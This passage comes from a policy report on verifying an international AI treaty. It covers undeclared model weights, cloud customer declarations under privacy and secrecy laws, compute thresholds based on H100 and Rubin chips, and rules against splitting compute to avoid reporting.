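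Syria has facilitated visits to 32 suspected sites and submitted reports on another 14, according to Rudaw, but probably more than half of the sites on the OPCW's list remain to be checked. In Libya, as in Syria, it took a change of government to reveal the missing weapons. Libya's new government declared chemical weapons in 2011 that Muammar Gaddafi's had hidden.

### Which of these clues exist for weights

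Inspectors in Syria had sites to visit, and an undeclared model would also leave some sites to inspect. Training T2 required a large data center, but the model fits on a portable drive. Running a copy takes sixteen H100s, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to register only clusters larger than that. A government could therefore store T2 and run it for a small group of officials without using any site it had to declare. Serving millions of people would take far more chips, and inspectors would have a much better chance of noticing.

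Samples are a weaker source of evidence. The barrels in Syria still contained traces of their contents after years in the ground, but weights leave nothing behind once other data have overwritten them. The nearest equivalent to a chemical sample is the text a model produces. If a company's service can do things that none of its declared models can, or makes the same unusual mistakes as a stolen model, inspectors have a reason to question the company. But they cannot sample text from a model that only its owner uses.

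Training, at least, should be well documented, because a large run leaves electricity bills, chip orders, activity logs and years of messages between engineers. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of its chips' work and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Aldermoor's 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. Tarnfield's new run used 226 million, and a gap of that size would be obvious. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 0.7 million, less than 0.1 per cent, and could easily fall within the register's margin of error. Many operators will also have thrown away their logs for models that predate the treaty.

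Witnesses may be the best source of evidence about undeclared models. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims, including those about AI models. Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, and some later move to competitors or other countries, so a company would struggle to keep an undeclared model secret for long. An undeclared copy of a model's weights would be easier to hide, because one person with access can make it in a few minutes and may be the only witness.

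## Declaring cloud customers under privacy and secrecy laws

Aldermoor's site declaration lists its chips but not the firms that rent them. If Tarnfield trained a model there and did not declare it, the international body would see a registered data center and have no reason to ask about Tarnfield. Aldermoor could identify Tarnfield as the renter, though only Tarnfield would know for certain what it ran on the chips. A treaty would therefore need a customer declaration, in which the provider names its large customers and states how much computing each one used.

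Al Ramiah and colleagues include customer identification among their tools for tracing compute. According to ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), the idea comes from laws against money laundering, which require banks to verify their customers' identities. Customer identification is legally harder than a chip register because the provider is reporting on somebody else.

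### What a provider can see

For Tarnfield's training run, the two companies could supply the following:

| Question | What Aldermoor can report | What only Tarnfield can state |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The company that signed and the account that paid | Any partner it is working for |
| How much did it use? | 226 million chip-hours, on 96,000 chips on average | Chips it rented elsewhere for the same run |
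| How large was the run? | At most 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| What kind of work was it? | Probably training, judging by power and traffic | Training, from no earlier model |
| What was it for? | Unknown | A general-purpose language model |

Aldermoor can complete its column from contracts, invoices and meters without opening any of Tarnfield's files. The upper limit on the run's size assumes full utilisation because Aldermoor may not know the actual rate.

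Power use and network traffic give some indication of what a customer is running. A training run produces heavy traffic between servers and draws a lot of power day and night, whereas a chatbot's load falls while its users sleep. But a model generating synthetic data also runs through the night, and a customer could run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern.

Baker and colleagues propose power sensors and network taps to check what chips are doing. A power sensor only shows how hard the chips are working. A tap intercepts the data they exchange, so it would need a much stronger legal justification. A customer declaration does not need taps, because the provider's own switches count the traffic.

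The purpose of a customer's work is a poor trigger for a duty to report, because the provider has to guess it. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2024, would have required providers to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have faced penalties for missing a run that they should have known about. A cautious provider might have watched its customers closely or reported nearly all of them. The number of chips or chip-hours is a better trigger, because the provider already measures it for billing.

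### Finding the customer behind the account

The same proposal would have required providers to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which it used the account. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome. Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers, but they would have had to collect the data from everyone because they could not otherwise tell who was foreign. A treaty that treated domestic and foreign customers alike would not require providers to tell them apart.

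A cloud provider can easily get the name and address of a customer that wants thousands of chips, because it will normally negotiate a contract and check the customer's credit before reserving that much hardware. It may still not know who owns or controls the company that signs the contract.

#### Owners and shell companies

The American proposal required providers to identify beneficial owners, defined as individuals who own at least 25 per cent of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. If five state investment funds each owned 20 per cent of an AI company, no individual would meet the ownership test, and a provider would have to decide whether some official had "substantial control", a term on which the department was still seeking comments.

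A treaty could also ask for the ultimate parent company, which would link Quillmere's subsidiaries wherever they signed their contracts. This would also reduce the personal data in the declaration, because the provider would need an individual's name only if no company or government stood behind the tenant.

A shell company can lie about its parent. The provider can look for warning signs, such as a firm with one director and no staff that prepays for 5,000 chips, but it has no power to search the firm's offices. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider needed only procedures that would give it a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity. A national authority could check more thoroughly by comparing the firm's answers with tax and company records.

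#### Resellers

A provider may sell computing to a reseller and never deal with the final customer. Under the proposal, American resellers would have had the same duties as providers. Foreign resellers would have needed a programme for identifying customers, and an American provider would have had to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days of learning that the reseller had failed to fix a fault in its programme. But the proposal exempted American providers' foreign subsidiaries, so a customer could have avoided its requirements by signing with a subsidiary.

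A treaty would close that gap in member states by requiring declarations from anyone who provides computing from a site on their territory. If a reseller refused to name its customers, the provider could declare the reseller as the tenant of all the chips it had bought access to. The reseller would then have to answer the national authority's questions.

#### One customer, several providers

Suppose providers must declare customers that use more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Quillmere's subsidiaries rent 600 H100s from each of four providers, so none of the providers declares them. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the 2,400 chips could perform 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A single training run across the four sites would be inefficient because the connections between them are slow, but Quillmere could train on one cluster and generate synthetic data on the others.

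One solution is for providers to report to their national authority from a much lower threshold, perhaps 100 chips. The authority would add up each group's use and declare to the international body only the groups using more than 1,000 chips. British chemical traders already report small amounts to their government for a similar reason. The reports would all have to identify companies in the same way, for example by the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators use. If the four providers were in different countries, the international body would have to add up the group's use, or Quillmere would have to declare the total itself.

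American export policy once had a limit of this type. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a rule of January 2025 let exporters ship a recipient a yearly total of up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. TPP is an American measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. The government never enforced the rule, so it provides no evidence of how well suppliers would have kept a joint count.

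### What became of the American proposal

The proposal combined two aims. President Trump's order of January 2021 addressed hackers who rent American servers for attacks, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added foreign training runs. The identity checks covered even free trial accounts because a hacker may need only one cheap server, whereas few customers rent enough chips for a large training run.

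Much of the opposition came from this breadth. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) described the checks as a threat to free speech and commerce online. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) represented hosting and cloud companies, most of them small or medium-sized. The coalition also joined a letter from several associations asking the department to reconsider. BSA, a software industry association, suggested separating the AI provisions from the hacking provisions and exempting services that do not rent out basic computing.

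The department estimated that the rule could affect from 25 to 1,837 companies. The lower figure was its count of core providers, and the higher one added every American telecommunications reseller in case they all resold cloud computing too. A rule limited to large AI clusters would probably have affected a number near the bottom of that range, so BSA was right to want the two aims kept apart.

The department has not finalized the proposal. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, ending the mandate for reports on training runs, but Trump's own order on identity checks remains in force.

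### Newer rules on remote access

American policy has since moved from reporting towards export controls. The Commerce Department said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

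The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that opening. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The data center's operator needs a licence if it starts serving such companies later. Suppliers and operators must both investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media use to recommend products and posts.

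"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 50 per cent utilisation, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Linked data centers count together, but Quillmere could stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

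Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule will require operators to trace companies to their ultimate parents, which is some of the hardest work in preparing a customer declaration. But it covers only customers connected with certain countries, and operators don't have to send the government a list of their other customers.

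The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, is closer to a reporting rule. It would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse of their services, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. Gottheimer said the bill would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it passes, voluntary reports about suspicious customers could not be used to calculate a national total.

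### What each body of law allows

The laws differ in whom they protect and in who may receive the information.

| Law or duty | Provider's report to its own government | Sending the report to the international body |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | Permitted if a statute requires it | Permitted with safeguards, which a treaty could supply |
| US Stored Communications Act | Forbidden without legal process, consent or a new exception | Not restricted once the government lawfully has the report |
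| Chinese data laws | Permitted | Open to the government; unclear for a firm acting alone |
| Secrecy clauses in contracts | Usually permitted if a statute requires it | Usually the same |
| Classified government contracts | Forbidden unless the government authorises it | Decided by the government |

#### European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies. Tarnfield's use of 226 million chip-hours is therefore not personal data, but the names of its account manager and beneficial owners are, as is the name of a researcher who rents chips personally. A declaration that gave only company names, registration numbers and chip-hours would fall largely outside the regulation.

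Where the regulation does apply, the provider needs a legal basis for sharing the data. The obvious basis is a legal obligation, but it has to come from EU law or a member state's law, so a European provider could not rely on an American rule to send its customers' details to Washington. The Commerce Department replied to such concerns in 2024 that either the data were not protected or an exemption would apply. A treaty would have a stronger legal basis if the EU or its members put the reporting duty into their own law.

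The GDPR requires a further justification for sending personal data abroad, and it applies much the same rules to sending data to an international organisation. It generally recognises a foreign authority's demand for data only if an international agreement supports it. The EU's Data Act has a similar rule for other data that cloud providers hold in Europe. France's blocking statute forbids handing over commercial or technical information for use in foreign proceedings, but makes an exception for treaties. These laws would therefore obstruct one state's demand for another's cloud records much more than they would obstruct declarations under a treaty that both had joined.

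In 2022, the EU's highest court struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public. A customer declaration that names owners would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if only the national authority could read those names.

#### United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the largest obstacle. It generally bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving records about a customer to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena. Unlike the GDPR, it protects corporate customers as well as individuals, so leaving out individuals' names would not solve the problem.

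SIIA (2024), a software trade group, pointed out that the name, address, telephone number and payment details in the proposed reports were basic subscriber information under the Act, and found no applicable exception. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but concluded that the reports would force providers to break the law. Salgado and Litt (2024) made the same objection in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Litt was formerly the top lawyer at the office that coordinates America's intelligence agencies, so the criticism also came from outside industry and privacy groups.

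The objection looks sound for most cloud services. An executive order cannot by itself override an act of Congress, and a rule that rests on the order's general emergency powers is open to the same challenge. The objection may be less certain for the largest clusters, because the Act covers services offered to the public, and a data center built for a single developer might not count as one. Carlton Fields discussed cloud companies' uncertainty about their status under the Act as early as 2012.

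Congress could remove the conflict by adding an exception. It would probably have to pass a law to implement an AI treaty anyway, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. Banking law provides a precedent. Congress required banks to report large cash transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1974.

The Act already lets a provider share a customer's records if the customer consents. Aldermoor could refuse to rent out more than 1,000 chips unless the customer agreed to a report. SIIA did not consider any of the Act's exceptions relevant to the 2024 proposal, but that proposal covered ordinary accounts, whose holders had little power to negotiate. An AI developer with lawyers and several providers to choose from is in a better position to consent, although a court might still object if the government made consent compulsory.

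The Act's ban on sharing these records covers only disclosure to American federal, state and local government bodies. On its face, the Act would therefore let a provider send a customer's name and chip-hours directly to an international organisation but not to the US national authority. A treaty should not rely on this direct route, because the national authority would then be unable to check the reports.

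#### China

China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, forbid companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. It is unclear whether an inspectorate like the OPCW would count as a law enforcement agency. Rules on state secrets and on exporting "important data" could also apply, and officials have wide discretion over what those terms cover.

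Under these laws, a Chinese provider could still report to its own government, which could then file a declaration. China already sends the OPCW information about its chemical plants this way. The laws would be harder to reconcile with a system in which companies reported directly to an international body.

Chinese tenants abroad are a harder case. If a data center operator in Malaysia asks a Chinese company's local subsidiary about its parent and its purpose, the subsidiary can describe its own work, but the parent may refuse to release records stored in China if they could reach a foreign authority. Independent checks on ownership are also risky. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five employees. If China were a member, its national authority could confirm the parent's identity. Otherwise, the Malaysian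 operator would have to accept an incomplete answer or lose the customer.

#### Contracts and classified work

Cloud contracts often promise to keep customer information confidential, but most allow disclosures that the law requires. They may require the provider to notify the customer first, which would not be a problem for a routine yearly report. A voluntary scheme would protect providers less, because a customer could argue that the law did not require the disclosure. Providers would have to amend old contracts that had no exception for legally required disclosures, unless the statute overrode them.

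A provider that works for an intelligence agency may have a duty not to reveal that the agency is a customer. An ordinary reporting law would not normally release it from that duty, so the government would have to make the declaration or authorise the provider to do so. The provider could still declare the chips and report the agency's chip-hours under "government". Other states might reasonably distrust that figure, since a government could include its largest training runs in it. America's law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and Congress could well demand a similar power over AI declarations.

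### Designs that reduce the conflict

Reporting only large tenants would remove most of the personal data, because individuals and small firms rarely rent more than 1,000 advanced chips. This would help considerably in Europe but less in the United States, where a large company's records have the same protection as a student's.

Coded identities would help with declarations to the international body. The national authority would keep Quillmere's name and send the international body a code, the number of chips and the countries involved. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But coding doesn't get around the American law, because the provider still has to give the customer's name to its own government.

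The code should be random, since outsiders could reverse a plain hash of a company number by trying every possible number. But if each country invented its own code, the international body could not tell that Quillmere's four codes belonged to the same group. The parent company's home country could issue one code for the whole group, and other members could ask for it. If that country had not joined, the first member to host the group could issue it instead.

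Declaring only totals by customer type would cause the least legal trouble. Aldermoor might report 610 million chip-hours in 2027 for AI developers, 120 million for other companies, 60 million for governments and 14 million for universities, with the rest idle. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal included a few such figures, including a provider's number of customers and of foreign accounts it had not verified. But nobody could find Tarnfield's 226 million chip-hours in Aldermoor's totals or notice that Quillmere was renting from four providers. Totals can also reveal a single customer's use, as a monthly total for AI developers would while Tarnfield rented the whole site.

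The Stored Communications Act does not stop cloud tenants from disclosing their own business, so they can make the declarations themselves. A tenant also knows the purpose of its work and its use of computing across all providers. But a dishonest tenant will not declare, and a foreign one may be beyond the national authority's reach.

The best arrangement would probably require tenants to declare once they exceeded the threshold and forbid providers to rent them that much computing without proof of a declaration. In the rental contract, the tenant would agree to let the provider confirm the tenant's identity and chip-hours to the national authority, which could then compare the two reports. Only the code and the usage figures would go to the international body. In the United States, this arrangement could start without amending the Stored Communications Act, but it would still need a law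 to make tenants declare. Congress might as well use that law to settle the question of consent too.

### The civil-liberties objection

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warns that companies forced to keep large stores of customer data will attract government demands for it and hackers who want to steal it. This is a serious objection to the 2024 proposal, because a journalist or dissident who rents a small server may have good reasons to hide that from a government, and providers would have had to keep identity records for two years after the account was last used or closed. The proposal might also have missed the worst offenders. Some companies told the department in an earlier consultation that skilled hackers would get past the checks.

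A customer declaration for large AI clusters would affect far fewer people. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $17.5 million a year. Nobody needs that many chips to publish a newspaper or organise a protest, and the provider already knows the names of customers that spend that much. The declaration would also give those names to the government, which is a real drawback, though most would be names of companies.

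This reply works only as long as the threshold stays high in practice. As computing becomes cheaper, ordinary businesses, universities and eventually some individuals may cross a threshold fixed in operations per second. The threshold above which American banks must report cash transactions stayed at $10,000 for half a century after 1972 while prices rose about sevenfold, so the duty gradually reached transactions worth much less in real terms. Governments may also find other uses for the list, such as investigating a foreign competitor or a company that has criticised them. Baker and colleagues accept that verification without adequate restraint could concentrate information and power, which is one reason they limit verification to large-scale computing. The implementing law could restrict the list to treaty purposes, set a date for deleting each entry and require a vote of the legislature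 to lower the threshold.

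## Setting the thresholds

Most thresholds in AI laws and proposals are round numbers, such as a limit of 1,000 chips for cloud customers. Treaty members could instead start from the training run they most want to know about and calculate how many chips it requires. The Convention's rules for Schedule 2 suggest how far below that number mandatory reporting should begin.

### Why Schedule 2 has two thresholds

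A Schedule 2 site must report once it exceeds a tenth of the quantity that makes it subject to inspection. British firms above the reporting threshold must also tick a box to say whether they have passed the inspection threshold, according to the UK government's guidance.

The tenfold gap between the two thresholds gives inspectors some warning. *AI data centers*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, found that the computing capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site growing at that pace would take almost two years to grow tenfold. If it reported every 90 days, it would file seven or eight reports before it became subject to inspection. But an operator with an empty hall could install all its chips at once, so a treaty would still have to require advance notice of large additions.

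The gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds also makes it harder to hide just below the inspection threshold. Suppose inspections began at 8,000 chips and smaller sites had no duty to report. An operator with 8,200 chips could leave out 3 per cent of them, blame a miscount if anyone noticed, and avoid reporting altogether. With a declaration threshold of 800 chips, the same lie would only spare the site a routine inspection, and its address, the operator's name and a chip count suspiciously close to the limit would stay on file. To avoid declaring the site, the operator would have to hide about nine in ten of its chips, in a building with power and cooling for all of them.

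### From a training run to a number of chips

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size that defines a frontier model in California's law. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which gives:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so about 7,900 H100s could finish the run in a year. That number could be the inspection threshold, and a tenth of it, 790 H100s, would be the declaration threshold. At 1.4 kW per chip, sites at these thresholds would draw about 11 MW and 1.1 MW.

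Assuming a year-long training run is cautious, because developers usually finish their largest runs within months. If the treaty assumed 90 days instead, the inspection threshold would rise to 32,000 chips, and a developer with 20,000 could finish the run in five months without an inspection. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs probably use 8-bit numbers, and an H100 is twice as fast at that precision. Using 8-bit figures would halve the one-year thresholds to about 4,000 and 400 chips. The comparisons below mostly use 16-bit figures, but a treaty would be safer with 8-bit ones.

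The thresholds depend most on the size of the training run. For 10^25 FLOP, they would be 790 and 79 chips, and for 10^24 they would be 79 and 8. Baker and colleagues give a reason to prefer the top of this range, arguing that a much lower threshold might intrude on consumer hardware, while a much higher one might miss future models close to the frontier.

### Testing the numbers in circulation

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which give thresholds. Two would require a licence above a certain computing speed. The threshold is 10^17 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and 10^18 FLOP/s in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The table lists both with the other thresholds in use and shows how long a site at each threshold would take to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

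| Threshold | Source | H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 16 | 500 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 79 years |
| 500 kW | EU energy reporting | 360 | 22 years |
| 1 MW | Proposed EIA survey | 710 | 11 years |
| 12 million TPP | US rule on remote access | 760 | 10 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 | 8 years |
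| 50 MW | US bill on data centers | 36,000 | 81 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | US executive order of 2023 | 100,000 | 29 days |

The EU and EIA thresholds leave out cooling, so about a tenth more chips would fit under them than the table shows.

Three of these numbers are close to 790 chips. For the EIA this is a coincidence, since the agency wants to study electricity use. The 50 MW threshold may suit a bill about pollution, but it would be useless here because an operator could train a model of 10^26 FLOP in less than three months at a site below it.

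Both licensing proposals pair a speed limit with a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A site at Aguirre's limit could finish such a run in about 290 days, which leaves no margin. A site at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need almost eight years, a margin close to the Convention's factor of ten.

### Sixteen chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies its limit of 16 H100-equivalents to memory as well as speed, to make it harder to train a model across many small clusters. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are in servers linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same task. Three servers in one building with eight H100s each are over the limit.

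The drafters chose a threshold of sixteen chips to fit their limits on training runs, since sixteen chips would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. Very few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. The drafters also expected a lower threshold to be even harder to enforce, though they say the number might have to fall to eight.

The obvious objection is that a limit of sixteen H100s is far too strict. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s roughly 2,500 years, and the resulting models did not cause a catastrophe. On this view, a limit several times higher would still be safe.

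But the limit should be compared with a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft bans training. On the drafters' own assumptions, 32 H100s could do that much in a year, so applying the Convention's factor of ten would give a limit of three chips. A limit of sixteen is lenient by that standard, and the real disagreement is about whether to ban runs of that size.

The drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend that figure in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. They argue that the limit should be well below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. They think current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, and they expect algorithms to improve for another year or two before any treaty takes effect. They concede that sixteen-chip clusters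 are probably too small to monitor reliably.

That caution makes sense for a ban, if one shares their view of the danger. It would be less necessary in a treaty that only required declarations, because if the threshold proved too high, members could lower it the next year. With too low a threshold, they would receive declarations even from university departments with a few servers, and could not check most of them.

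### The same calculation with a 2026 chip

Nvidia's Rubin chip, which is now entering full production, has a peak speed of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Nvidia fits 40,000 of these chips into a 100 MW site, which is 2.5 kW per chip.

| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to finish 10^26 FLOP in a year | 7,900 | 2,000 |
| One tenth of that | 790 | 200 |
| Power for one tenth | 1.1 MW | 0.5 MW |
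| Chips in 50 MW | 36,000 | 20,000 |
| Time for a 50 MW site to finish the run | 81 days | 36 days |

The EU's 500 kW threshold is slightly too strict for H100s but almost exactly right for Rubins. The 50 MW threshold looks even worse than before. A Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so the 50 MW site could finish the run in about eight days at 8-bit if utilisation stayed at 40 per cent.

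The draft treaty's sixteen-chip limit also becomes tighter with newer chips, because the treaty scores chips by TPP and a Rubin scores 8.8 times as much as an H100. Two Rubins would exceed the limit. A treaty should therefore state its thresholds in FLOP/s at a fixed precision. The threshold for declarations would be about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The international body would use its table of chip speeds to convert each threshold into a number of each chip.

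### Splitting and adding up

A firm can stay below any threshold by dividing its computing into smaller parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the term "compute structuring" for spreading a training run over several cloud providers to avoid reports. The name comes from "structuring" in banking, where customers break up large cash payments for the same reason.

Suppose Quillmere wants 8,000 H100s, enough to finish the run in a year, and the declaration threshold is 790. It could split them like this:

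| Threshold applies to | How Quillmere avoids it | Rule that adds the parts up |
|---|---|---|
| Each site | 11 sites with about 730 chips each | Count all sites under the same control together |
| Each owner | 11 leasing companies that own 730 chips each | Count companies with the same parent together, and count leased chips for the firm that operates them |
| Each customer | 730 chips from each of 11 providers | Add up the whole group's use across providers |
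| Each country | 730 chips in each of 11 countries that have no others | Have Quillmere's home country report chips that its firms own or rent abroad |

#### Sites

Splitting a run among sites used to be much more expensive than running it at one. Scher and Thiergart expect the extra cost to become affordable, and give the example of a run that costs 30 per cent more over 20 data centers than at one. With that increase, Quillmere would need about 10,300 chips, or 14 sites just below the threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

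A rule for adding up chips at different sites could be based on distance, connection speed or control. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, which is sensible for a survey but would be easy to avoid in a treaty. The draft treaty's test of 25 gigabits per second would miss training methods that work over an ordinary internet connection, although its rule on chips that share a task should cover them. Control is the better test. Baker and colleagues treat chips in many places as one large cluster if a single entity controls them, and a treaty could do the same. Quillmere would then declare all eleven sites, each with its own address, because together they exceed 790 chips.

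#### Owners

A threshold for owners would cover most of the world's compute with few declarations. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. But the owner of the chips is often not the firm that uses them, so owner totals are most useful for finding sites that belong together.

#### Customers

For customers, chip-hours are a better measure than the number of chips, because someone may rent a large cluster for only a few weeks. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours on H100s, so a limit set at a tenth of that would be 6.9 million. The limit should apply to any twelve months in a row. If it applied to calendar years, Quillmere could use 6 million chip-hours from October to December and another 6 million from January to March without crossing it.

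#### Countries

A threshold based on national totals is hard to avoid by splitting up chips within a country, provided that sellers and small owners report every chip to the national authority. Computing abroad is the main gap. If Quillmere's home country reported Quillmere's foreign computing on a separate line, host countries could still include the same chips in their own totals without double counting.

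#### Splitting as an offence

Adding-up rules can't cover every arrangement, so a treaty should also ban splitting intended to avoid a report. American banking law bans splitting cash transactions for this purpose, even if the money is legal. The draft treaty forbids states to break up clusters or rotate chips among sites to evade its limits. Intent would be hard to prove, since a university may have twelve small clusters because twelve departments each set one up without consulting the others. But the rule would matter for a firm like Quillmere, whose emails might show that it kept every contract to 730 chips to avoid reporting.

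### How many sites each threshold would cover

Nobody publishes a full count of AI data centers by size. Epoch AI lists 99, with a combined 15.7 GW of computing equipment, and estimates that they hold 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers of all kinds exceeded 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 exceeded 0.1 MW. Most of those probably had few or no AI chips. Arnold (2026) of BloombergNEF counts 831 sites where companies were building data centers in September 2025, averaging about 28 MW each.

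These figures allow only rough estimates:

| Threshold | H100s | AI data centers above it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 36,000 | 100 to 300 |
| 11 MW | 7,900 | 300 to 1,500 |
| 1.1 MW | 790 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| 0.5 MW | 360 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Tens of thousands, perhaps many more |

The number of chips limits how many sites could meet a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, enough for at most 2,600 sites with 7,900 chips each or 26,000 sites with 790 each. The true numbers must be far lower, because the biggest companies concentrate their chips in very large sites. The EIA expects about 1,400 American data centers to answer a survey with a threshold close to 1.1 MW, and many of those will have no AI chips.

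A declaration threshold of 790 H100s would therefore produce a system no larger than the Convention's, which has 5,502 facilities. If the threshold applied to owners instead of facilities, there would be fewer declarations. Apart from the five largest, at most about 740 owners could have 7,900 chips each. Nobody can make a similar estimate for customers, because many rental contracts are secret. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that developers use, whether owned or rented, cover only five developers.

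The inspection threshold is also close to the size at which outsiders can find a site without help. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, because large cooling towers look odd next to a building of 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole data center fits into a 12-metre container.

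The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Epoch AI also notes that Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. An operator that didn't declare 7,900 chips would still run a real risk of being caught, while one with 790 would mostly risk exposure through sales records or employees who talk.

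### How better algorithms weaken a fixed number

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many H100s would then be needed to achieve in a year of training what takes 7,900 today.

| Yearly factor | Today | After one year | After two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
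|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,900 | 2,600 | 880 | 5.6 years |
| 60 | 7,900 | 130 | 2 | 1.5 years |

At the slower rate, progress offsets the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about two years. A site just large enough to be declared could then train a model that once needed a site large enough to be inspected. At the faster rate, this takes less than seven months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

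The treaty's thresholds would therefore have to fall. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Either government could protect its own companies by doing nothing. A better default would be to cut the thresholds automatically each year, perhaps to a third of the previous year's level, unless members voted against it.

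Automatic cuts to the threshold would not work for long. After two years, it would be 88 H100s, a cluster about the size of the container that no satellite can identify. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible eventually if progress continues, for example once a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett and the treaty's drafters therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, a much larger demand than yearly declarations.

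The frontier, however, is moving up. The largest data center had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. The current leader, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has almost 1.5 million and could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a day at 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation. Baker and colleagues want their definition of large-scale computing to follow the frontier, which would mean raising the threshold over time. They avoid tying the definition to today's chips because consumers may one day own hardware as fast.

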